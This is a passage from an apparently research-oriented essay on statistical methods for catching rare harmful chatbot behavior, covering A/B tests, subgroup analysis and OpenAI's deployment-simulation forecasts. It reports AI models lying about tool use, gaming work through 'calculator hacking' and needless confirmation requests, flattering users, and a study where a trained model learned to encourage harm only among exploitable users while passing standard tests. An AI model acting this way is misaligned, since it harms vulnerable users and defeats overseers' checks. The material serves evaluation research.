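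Behaviors outside the named set can go into a wider exploratory set, where an alarm is a reason to investigate. Benjamini–Hochberg suits this set well, perhaps with a limit of 20% instead of 5%, since the company can tolerate one false lead in five. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, recommend controlling the false discovery rate as a compromise when a trial compares several treatments with one control group. A chatbot company faces the same situation when it tests several candidate models at once.

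### Repeating the test on fresh data

Retesting after an alarm, which saves replies when a company tests one behavior, can also replace a strict threshold when it tests many. Suppose the company tests 20 behaviors for rises at 5% each, then collects a fresh sample of the same size and retests only the behaviors that raised an alarm, again at 5%. An unchanged behavior will raise a false alarm in both tests 0.25% of the time. Across all 20 behaviors, the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm is about 4.9%, almost the same as with Bonferroni. With 471,000 replies per arm in each sample, retesting has a 77% chance of confirming a doubling from 5 per 100,000, compared with a 50% chance of detecting it with a single Bonferroni test for rises on the first sample (own arithmetic).

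The second sample requires little extra grading. OpenAI's graders use a separate prompt for each behavior, so labeling one reply for 20 behaviors takes 20 gradings. The first sample would take 9.4 million gradings per arm. If nothing has changed, one behavior on average goes on to the retest, which adds about 0.5 million. A single Bonferroni test with the same power would take 15 million (own arithmetic). However, 64% of harmless releases would have to wait for a second sample.

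The fresh sample must be new conversations, preferably with different users, because regrading the old ones would mostly reproduce the same chance differences. A retest also can't correct for a grader that errs more in one arm, because the grader will make the same mistakes.

### Pooling related behaviors

A company can also combine related behaviors into one metric, which increases the number of cases and leaves fewer tests to correct for. Suppose five behaviors each occur in 5 of every 100,000 replies, never in the same reply, and all rise by 50%. Detecting the rise in any one of them takes about 1.6 million replies per arm, but detecting it in the total takes 314,000. If only one of the five rises by 50%, however, the total rises by 10%, and the pooled test needs 6.6 million replies per arm (own arithmetic). Pooling therefore works well when one cause, such as a more agreeable model, changes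 all the behaviors in the same direction.

Pooling several behaviors into one rate can hide changes in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, calculator hacking rose from 11.0 to 35.2 per 100,000, while "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, fell from 45.0 to 17.6. Both are ways of avoiding work, so a company might reasonably have pooled them. The combined rate fell from 56.0 to 52.8, which looks like a slight improvement. Detecting the rise in calculator hacking alone would take about 62,000 replies per arm, but detecting any change in the combined rate would take over 8 million, and that change would be a fall (own arithmetic).

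Common behaviors can also hide changes in rare ones when a metric combines them. The 11 kinds of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 add up to 311.5 per 100,000, including 3.7 for self-harm advice. If self-harm advice doubled, the total would rise by only 1.2% (own arithmetic). Giving severe behaviors more weight would help, but then a few rare cases would cause most of the random variation in the metric.

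Drug safety researchers have methods that keep some of the benefit of grouping side effects without adding them all together. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* describes procedures that group side effects, for example by body system, and often represent each group by its smallest P value, so an opposite change elsewhere in the group can't cancel that signal.

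Haguinet and colleagues tested a method that searches a whole hierarchy of side effects, from single symptoms to broad categories. One version, which compares vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, works like this:

1. At every level of the hierarchy, calculate how strongly the cases suggest an excess in the vaccinated group, and record the highest score.
2. Reassign the cases to the two groups at random many times, and record the highest score each time.
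3. Raise an alarm for any side effect or category whose real score exceeds almost all of those random highest scores.

The random reassignments go through the same search, so they show how high the best score tends to get by luck alone. In data from two large trials of a shingles vaccine, this version flagged 38 known side effects, and 90% of its alarms were correct. Another version, which compared different periods after vaccination in the same people, flagged 80, but only 60% of its alarms were correct.

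A chatbot company could use the same idea by reassigning whole users, with all their labeled replies, to the two arms. This would preserve any overlap between categories, such as hate and harassment. The Bonferroni correction ignores that overlap, which can make it much stricter than necessary. When Schultzberg simulated eight almost perfectly correlated metrics with no real effects, the correction produced false alarms only 1.2% of the time instead of 5%.

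### A bound for behaviors nobody has foreseen

All of these methods need a list of behaviors. For kinds of misbehavior that weren't on their list, Williams and colleagues had only the detection limit of 2.86 per 100,000. They registered the rule that sets this limit before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations. The rule assumes that there are at most 10 new kinds and that the audit finds any kind appearing at least 10 times. It allows a 5% total risk of missing a sufficiently common kind.

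The calculation starts with a Bonferroni correction. Dividing 5% by 10 allows each new kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If a kind of misbehavior has rate θ, the number of times it appears in N independent conversations follows a binomial distribution, so the threshold is the smallest θ for which

P(Binomial(N, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.05 / 10

A behavior with an expected count of 10 has almost a 50% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The expected count has to be about 20 to lower that chance to 0.5%. In roughly 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's conversations, so if the assumptions are right, Williams and colleagues can rule out, at the 5% level, any new kind that occurs at or above that rate.

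The limit of 10 new kinds hardly affects the threshold. Allowing 100 kinds would raise it only to 3.4 per 100,000. The number of appearances the audit requires matters much more. Requiring 50 instead of 10 would raise the threshold to 10 per 100,000, and requiring 100 would raise it to about 18. Sample size also matters. A treatment arm of 471,000 conversations would give a threshold of 4.2 per 100,000, and one of 14,750 would give about 136 (own arithmetic).

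The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a kind of misbehavior that appears 10 times. Ten cases in 700,000 conversations is one in 70,000, and the audit has to recognize them as a pattern without knowing what to look for. The only positive evidence is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that was the most common misaligned behavior in any of the versions studied, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch behaviors near the threshold. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited, and OpenAI warns that large-scale audits won't necessarily catch every new failure.

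An audit might detect only some cases of misbehavior. If it had a 50% chance of detecting each one and still needed to detect 10, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000 (own arithmetic), though a larger sample could make up for this. An audit might also fail to recognize a certain kind of reply as misbehavior, perhaps because each example looks harmless by itself, in which case no increase in sample size would help.

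A company could measure how often its audit misses unusual behaviors by planting examples. It could define 30 such behaviors, insert 10 replies showing each one into a large sample of ordinary conversations, and run the audit without telling the reviewers. Even if the audit found all 30, the upper 95% limit on the share of such behaviors it misses would be about 10%. To get that limit below 5%, the company would have to plant about 60 behaviors and the audit would have to find them all (own arithmetic). The result would still apply only to misbehavior that resembles the planted examples.

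## When behavior changes for only a few users

Suppose people are satisfied with 80% of their conversations with a chatbot. With a new version, satisfaction drops to 40% for conversations about grief, which make up 1% of the total, and nothing else changes. Overall satisfaction falls from 80.0% to 79.6%, and an A/B test needs about 158,000 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the company knows in advance to check conversations about grief, it needs only about 20 of them per arm, which it would find among roughly 2,000 conversations of all kinds per arm (own arithmetic). An exact test, which is safer with such small numbers, would need nearly 30 grief conversations per arm.

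A change that differs between groups of users or kinds of conversation is called a subpopulation effect, and averaging dilutes it. If a share s of conversations changes by d, the average changes by s × d. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the change, so if 1% of conversations change by d, a test of the average needs about 10,000 times as many conversations as it would if all of them changed by d.

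The average can also rise. If the new version increases satisfaction with the other 99% of conversations from 80% to 81%, overall satisfaction rises to 80.6%, even though satisfaction with the grief conversations has halved (own arithmetic).

### Harmful replies that people like

People who get flattering replies are often pleased with them, so the grief example's assumption that worse replies make people unhappy does not always hold. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the narrator in a dispute adapted from an online forum, whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that endorsed or criticized the narrator's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own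 lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. When the replies came from an AI, they also rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. In the live conversations, flattery made people about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. An A/B test that measured quality ratings and return visits would probably have favored the flattering chatbot.

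The critical chatbot is an extreme comparison, because a company would rarely choose between flattery and open disapproval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging version of a chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

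Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and also when the user seemed to have already adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and some of those users said they regretted doing so. This evidence is observational and comes from people who chose to leave a rating, so it can't show how they would have rated a better reply.

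Ratings may therefore reveal harms that users notice but hide those they don't. Splitting satisfaction by topic would expose the problem in the grief example. For flattery or delusions, the same split could make the most harmful group of conversations look like the most successful one, so a company also needs a grader to label what the chatbot did.

### A model that learned to exploit 2% of users

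*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how training could produce a harmful change that affects very few people. The researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to many users, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like those with the best feedback and fewer like those with the worst.

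In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good feedback if the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change in behavior, since the model's scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved models' scores on such tests but didn't remove much of the harmful behavior in the therapy setting.

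An A/B test could detect a behavior change that affects only a few users much more easily with a grader than with satisfaction ratings. Suppose therapy-style conversations make up 1% of traffic, 2% of them involve a gameable user, and the new version encourages harm in all of those. If satisfaction among these users rises from 50% to 90%, overall satisfaction rises by only 0.008 percentage points. But the rate of harmful encouragement might rise from 5 to 25 per 100,000 conversations. With a perfect grader, the test would detect that increase with about 59,000 conversations per arm (own arithmetic).

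The experiment used simulated users and small models from 2024, so it shows that this kind of targeting is possible but not how often it happens. Two later cases involving real systems do not show a released chatbot singling out vulnerable people. In 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a GPT-4o update, which it soon withdrew, but that model flattered users widely. In 2026 Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and provides a training signal for chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful deference. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not greatly change the share of harmful ones.

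### How emotional use is concentrated

Even without targeting, a change in how a chatbot handles emotional conversations will mostly affect the people who have them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. An automatic grader checked for signs of emotional engagement, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. For most users, most of these signs appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations, if at all. The signs appeared regularly for the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people.

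These were already unusually heavy users, so emotional use is probably even more concentrated among ChatGPT users as a whole. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the impact of emotional use "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". The figures suggest that a company worried about emotional dependence should report results separately for the users most likely to develop it. However, emotional use isn't harmful in itself, and the figures don't show how often the chatbot responded badly.

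### Comparing only conversations that could differ

Sometimes a company knows exactly which conversations an update can affect. If the update adds an instruction that applies only to conversations about self-harm, all other conversations are the same in both arms, and a triggered analysis leaves them out. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) shows that including unaffected users increases the variance and can also dilute the effect.

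To get the effect on all users, analysts multiply the effect among triggered users by the share of users triggered, as *Zero to Hero* (2021) explains. In the grief example, a 40-point fall in 1% of conversations gives an overall fall of 0.4 points. The ordinary analysis estimates the same figure, but with far more noise.

A new model is harder to analyze this way because it changes the wording of almost every reply. The company could instead define a trigger as a message to which one version gives a flattering reply and the other doesn't. Both versions would then have to answer each message, although the user would see only one answer. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that finding every case where two versions differ takes a lot of resources. It analyzes a method that uses fewer resources by checking only a sample. The method's bias shrinks in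 inverse proportion to the sample size.

The company also has to decide whether to count only the triggered conversations or everything a triggered user does afterward. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* reports that the second approach is more common, because it doesn't assume that the effect ends with the session. The second approach seems right for delusions. If a chatbot tells someone on Monday that their neighbors are spying on them, a conversation that starts with a question about locks may show the consequences on Thursday.

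### Groups that form after the test begins

Triggered analysis works only if the new version doesn't change who gets triggered. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) formally states the assumption that no one's assignment to an arm affects whether any user is triggered. A chatbot can easily break this assumption, since people may bring more personal problems to a version that seems warmer.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 conversations about serious relationship problems, and the chatbot gives bad advice in 20% of them. The new version handles these conversations no better, but its warmth attracts another 1,000 about minor problems, with bad advice in 5%. The number of relationship conversations with bad advice rises from 200 to 250, but the rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, which looks like a large improvement (own arithmetic).

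Random assignment makes the arms comparable only at the start of the test. An analyst can preserve that comparability by grouping users by their behavior before the test, or by classifying each user's first conversation from the opening message, which the user writes before either version replies. It is also fair to compare the number of harmful conversations per assigned user. A simple check is to count the triggered conversations in each arm. With about 1,580 expected in each, a gap of more than 110 would be hard to explain by chance if the conversations are independent (own arithmetic).

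In a four-week trial of ChatGPT, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, although people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Phang and colleagues report that both voice modes were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, after controlling for how long people used ChatGPT.

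The second comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of voice, because the voice could change how long people use the chatbot. An engaging voice might keep lonely people talking for longer, and then heavy users in the voice and text groups would be different kinds of people. The engaging voice with no set task was in fact the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. We also can't tell from the link between heavy use and loneliness which caused the other, and OpenAI says the link doesn't establish causation.

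The trial was also small for studying heavy users. Of the 981 participants who finished, the top tenth by usage was about 98 people, or about 11 in each of the nine conditions (own arithmetic).

### Testing whether an effect differs between groups

A well-chosen subgroup can greatly reduce the sample a test needs. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's figures, a new version doubled the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice, which raised the rate across all personal guidance from 9% to 12%. Detecting that increase would take about 1,600 guidance conversations per arm, which would require a sample of about 27,000 conversations of all kinds. A test limited to relationship advice would need only 55 such conversations per arm, from a sample of about 7,600 (own arithmetic). The company has to choose the subgroup before it sees the results, just as it does with the behaviors it measures.

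Testing each group separately doesn't show whether the effect differs between them. Suppose flattery rises by 5 points among new users and by 3 points among long-standing ones, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only the first rise is statistically significant, but the difference between the two rises is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is weak evidence that the new version affects new users more.

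An interaction test examines that difference directly, and it usually needs a much larger sample. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) derives the factor for a medical trial with equal arms. If a share r of participants belongs to one group, the estimate for that group has a variance 1/r times as large as the estimate for everyone. The other group's variance is 1/(1 − r) times as large. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, so the required sample becomes

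n(interaction) = n / [r(1 − r)]

where n is the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size. With two equal groups, r(1 − r) is 1/4, so the interaction test needs four times the sample. Unequal groups need more. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that the smallest combination of group and arm contributes most to the variance, so even a very large test can have little power if few vulnerable people are in it.

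In the flattery example, 14,750 replies per arm can detect an average rise of one percentage point. Detecting whether the rise is one point larger in one half of users than in the other takes about 59,000 per arm. If the difference is only half a point, the number quadruples again to 236,000 (own arithmetic). *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) gives the same 16-fold increase and warns that researchers often plan a study for its main effect and then report smaller effects as well.

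The factor of four applies to an interaction as large as the average effect. The subpopulation effect in the grief example was so easy to detect because the interaction there is much larger. The change in grief conversations differs from the change in other conversations by 40 points, which is 100 times the average change. An interaction test would therefore need only about 2,000 conversations per arm, compared with 158,000 to detect the average change (own arithmetic). Interaction tests are much better at detecting a large effect concentrated in a few people than slight differences in an effect that everyone experiences.

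Published studies of flattery have mostly been too small to find moderate differences between people. Cheng and colleagues found no trait that significantly changed how much people preferred flattering replies. But even if the preference had been three times as strong in one half of participants as in the other, an interaction test in their live experiment would have had only about a 64% chance of detecting the difference, before correcting for testing several traits. Ibrahim and colleagues report that weaker social ties, agreeableness and trust in AI made no significant difference in a three-week study with about 340 people per arm. By our calculation, that study would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting an interaction as large as its main effects, which were about 0.2 standard deviations.

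These results make it unlikely that only a small vulnerable group responds to flattery, since the average effects were clear in samples of ordinary adults. But they provide little evidence about people in a psychotic or suicidal crisis, because such samples would contain very few of them.

An interaction test checks whether a change differs between groups, which is often not what a safety decision depends on. If unsafe advice has doubled among people in distress, the company should act whether or not it has also doubled among everyone else. The difference between groups matters more for choosing a remedy, such as changing how the chatbot handles one topic instead of withdrawing the whole model.

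### Searching for groups nobody specified

A company won't always know which group to check. One way to search is a causal forest, which extends a common machine-learning method to randomized experiments. It works roughly like this:

1. Take a random part of the data and divide it in two.
2. Use the first half to build a decision tree. The tree repeatedly splits users by characteristics recorded before the test, such as their usual topics or how often they write at night, and chooses the splits that best separate users with different effects.
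3. Use the second half to estimate the difference between the arms within each final group. Because these users had no part in choosing the groups, the estimate isn't biased by the search.
4. Repeat this for thousands of trees and combine the results into an estimated effect for each kind of user.

The company can then identify the 10% of users with the largest predicted harm and compare the arms among fresh users with the same characteristics. This is a good way to find an unexpected pattern in satisfaction or flattery.

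The forest is a poor way to study very rare behaviors. A test with 471,000 replies per arm can detect a doubling from 5 per 100,000, but the two arms together contain only about 71 cases. Split among ten groups, that is about seven cases each (own arithmetic), too few to show which groups account for the rise. A person who read all 71 conversations might well notice a common theme that the forest would miss.

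The main objection to any such search is that it produces false findings. Checking 20 behaviors in each of ten groups takes 200 tests, which need the same kinds of correction as testing many behaviors at once. Small groups also exaggerate real effects. Suppose flattery rises from 10% to 11% in every group, and the company divides its 14,750 replies per arm equally among ten groups. A measured rise within one group is significant only if it is at least 2.2 points, more than twice the true rise. About two of the ten groups will show an apparent fall (own arithmetic), and it would be easy to invent a reason why the new version helped those users.

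### Counting the worst-affected users

Another approach is to measure the tail of the distribution, meaning the users with the worst results, instead of averaging over all conversations. This doesn't require the company to know who is vulnerable. Possible metrics include the share of users who are flattered in at least half of their conversations and the flattery rate that only one user in a hundred exceeds.

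Suppose each user has 20 conversations. Under the old version, the chatbot flatters 1% of users in 20% of their conversations, and everyone else in 5%. The new version raises the first group's rate to 60% and lowers everyone else's to 4.6%. The average stays at about 5.15%, so no realistic A/B test of the average would detect the change. But the share of users who get flattery in at least half of their conversations rises from 0.003% to 0.87%, which a test could detect with about 900 users per arm (own arithmetic).

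This metric needs many graded conversations from each user, and it is more sensitive to changes in how much people use the chatbot. Phang and colleagues note that if one flagged message is enough to count a conversation, long conversations are more likely to be false positives. A grader that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 will wrongly flag about 1% of ten-message conversations and 5% of 50-message ones (own arithmetic). A version that made conversations longer could therefore appear to create more badly affected users. Grading the same number of messages from each user avoids most of this problem.

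### Identifying vulnerable users

To check vulnerable users directly, a company first has to identify them. Phang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT didn't collect much of the information they would have liked to control for, such as gender and previous experience with AI. Loneliness or a history of psychosis would be even harder to find out about. A grader can look for signs of them in people's conversations, but it will make mistakes.

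Even an inaccurate grader can greatly reduce the number of conversations a test needs. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, as in the Claude study, and a new version lowers satisfaction with those conversations from 80% to 40%. A grader flags 80% of those conversations but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only 21% of the flagged conversations involve a vulnerable user, so satisfaction among them falls by 8 points. To detect that drop, the test needs about 400 flagged conversations per arm, so the grader must check about 32,000 per arm. Without the grader, the test would need 1.4 million per arm (own arithmetic).

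Privacy is a harder problem, because labeling someone as suicidal or delusional creates a sensitive record that the company could misuse or lose in a breach. In the ChatGPT study, an automated system classified the conversations and kept only the labels. That protects what people wrote, but a label such as "emotionally dependent" is still sensitive when tied to an account. For many A/B tests, it should be enough to compute the totals for each arm and then delete the individual labels.

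Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and opt into any experiment on emotional well-being. This is reasonable for research that deliberately looks for psychological harm, but people in a crisis may be less likely to volunteer. A company could reserve opt-in trials for questions about well-being and still run a grader on its routine releases without asking for consent. It would be strange to require consent to check a model for harm but not to release it untested.

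### Harm that builds up over weeks

A short test can miss a harm that develops slowly, no matter how many people take part. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. Most of the topics involved doing something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic approval could do some damage.

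After each session, people rated the flattering chatbot as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and they felt better. Over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. A company that looked only at session ratings would have missed this difference in satisfaction.

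The evidence for this harm is still fairly weak, because the difference was small and the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory outcome. Early in the study, participants also became more willing to ask the chatbot for personal advice instead of asking friends and family, so a short test may be enough to detect some effects of flattery. Nobody yet knows whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

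An A/B test could include enough people to detect a difference this large. About 390 per arm would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (own arithmetic). But chat logs don't record how people feel about their friends, so the company would have to survey users. Those who answer a voluntary survey may differ from those who don't, and if the chatbot version affected who answered, the comparison would be biased.

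When harm appears in conversations, a longer test can need far fewer replies to detect it. Suppose unsafe replies start at 5 per 100,000, and each week with the new version adds another 1 per 100,000 as users become more dependent on it. Detecting the rise from 5 to 6 in the first week takes about 8.6 million replies per arm. In the tenth week, when the rate is 15, 157,000 replies per arm are enough (own arithmetic). A small treatment arm that runs for ten weeks would be much more useful than a very large one that runs for seven days, provided each user stays in the same arm throughout.

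An analyst can also test whether the gap between the arms is growing (a version-by-time interaction). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used this approach over 20 daily sessions to study AI that seeks a relationship with its user. Phang and colleagues instead measured a trend for each heavy user. The share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most of them but rose for a small group. Without random assignment, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in those people's lives caused the rise. Researchers could find out with an A/B test by comparing how many users in each arm show a rising trend.

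People also drop out of long tests. Of the 2,539 people recruited for the ChatGPT trial, only 981 completed it. In a product test, someone who becomes seriously ill may stop using the chatbot, and the remaining users will look healthier than the original group. Comparing how many people leave each arm can help detect this problem, but equal numbers don't guarantee that the same kinds of people left.

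Few companies will want to delay every release by ten weeks. They can avoid the delay by releasing the new version while keeping a small random group of users on the old one for several months. This method reveals a slow harm only after most users have been exposed to it, so it suits modest changes better than a model the company already has reason to distrust.

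## Replaying real conversations and searching for rare failures

An A/B test can reveal harm only after some users have received harmful replies. In a replay test, the new model answers messages that people have already sent, and only graders read the answers, so no users see harmful replies. A company can therefore run one before any A/B test, on as many past conversations as its budget allows. But the people who wrote the messages never see the new replies, so the test can't show how they would have reacted.

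### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Williams and colleagues developed a replay test called deployment simulation to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model will misbehave. It works like this:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
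3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has described before, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each behavior on the list, grade the replies, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. If the company releases the model, grade a sample of live conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Because the sample is random, distressed users and programmers appear in it about as often as they do in real use. Unlike a failure rate on difficult prompts, a simulated rate of 5 per 100,000 is therefore a direct forecast of the live rate.

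Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, and a model that knows it is being tested might behave better. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.2 had to classify conversations as real use or a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all traditional evaluations as tests.

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, then compared the forecasts with live conversations from the second and third weeks after its release. They registered their first forecasts before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones in April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. They also produced forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were released, which is weaker evidence because the team could already have known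 how the models behaved.

### Forecasts and observed rates

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. In 13 cases, the live rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between successive versions and OpenAI also had results from difficult prompts. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No version had given an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so their results couldn't predict a change in either direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

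Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Across the three releases the median error was a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
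| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. For self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, the old model's rate predicted the new model's rate slightly better than the simulation did.

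The forecast also tended to err in the dangerous direction. It was too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content (own count).

Williams and colleagues preregistered a stricter comparison, between the simulation's forecasts and the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of cases later observed. Overall, the simulation's forecasts scored slightly worse than assuming no change (p = 0.66). They scored better for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

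This result is weaker evidence against the simulation than it seems, because common behaviors dominate the score. Without fabricated facts, one of the 20 behaviors, the total would have favored the simulation (own arithmetic). Dropping a category after seeing the results doesn't prove the simulation is better, but it shows how much the result depends on that one behavior. Approving a release based on these forecasts alone would still be hard to justify, because a company wants warning of large changes it doesn't expect, and the simulation gave no warning about emotional reliance.

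### Where the errors came from

To find out whether the errors came from the simulation or from a change in what people talked about, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations. The model and the period were the same, so any difference between the simulated and live replies had to come from the simulation.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced the live product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, so a change in what people talked about probably can't account for all of that error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product. They have since corrected this, but nobody has published a forecast that shows how much the correction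 helps.

Tools cause a more lasting problem. A model that searches the web during a replay may find different pages than it would have on the original day, and a model that edits files could damage real ones. For coding agents, OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the second model got access to the original conversation, the code as it stood that day, past tool responses and read-only network services.

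Chance also affects forecasts of rare behaviors. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If the GPT-5.4 forecasts used about 200,000 replies, the number of conversations available from GPT-5.2, the self-harm forecast rests on about 11 cases and the emotional reliance forecast on about 21. The 95% confidence interval for emotional reliance would then be roughly 6.5 to 16 per 100,000 (own arithmetic). The live rate was 32.1 per 100,000, far above that range, so grading more replies in the same simulation would mostly have made the forecast more precise without correcting it.

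Comparing two simulated rates removes some of these errors. If the simulation halves every rate, for example, the ratio between the new version's rate and the old one's is still correct. The direction forecasts compared simulated rates for both versions, which is probably one reason they were more reliable than the rate forecasts. A company that uses replay to look for a behavioral shift should therefore replay both versions.

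### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. The WildChat collection contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts of behavior rates based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the higher rate of a given behavior 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to support a release decision.

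Sheahan and Carroll ran the same test on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Forecasts with that much error can separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't show that a rare failure has doubled. The method reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the live one, even though nobody had seen that behavior when the conversations took place.

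The conversations poorly represent some current uses. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviors involving tools and long tasks than for the others. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts or paranoid beliefs, so the collection could be least useful for the conversations where unsafe advice matters most.

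Public conversations do let outsiders compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Their ranking was almost identical to a published one for the 11 models that appeared in both. The published ranking was based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The rankings may agree only because both reflect common faults such as overconfidence. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models.

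### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

In a replay, both versions of the chatbot can answer the same message, whereas in an A/B test only one version replies to each message. The analyst can therefore compare the replayed answers in pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

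The usual method for yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt on which the versions agree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example comparing an old and a new method on 20 tasks. Both succeed on seven tasks and both fail on four, so those 11 can't show which method is better. Of the other nine, the new method succeeds on eight and the old one on one. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time (own arithmetic).

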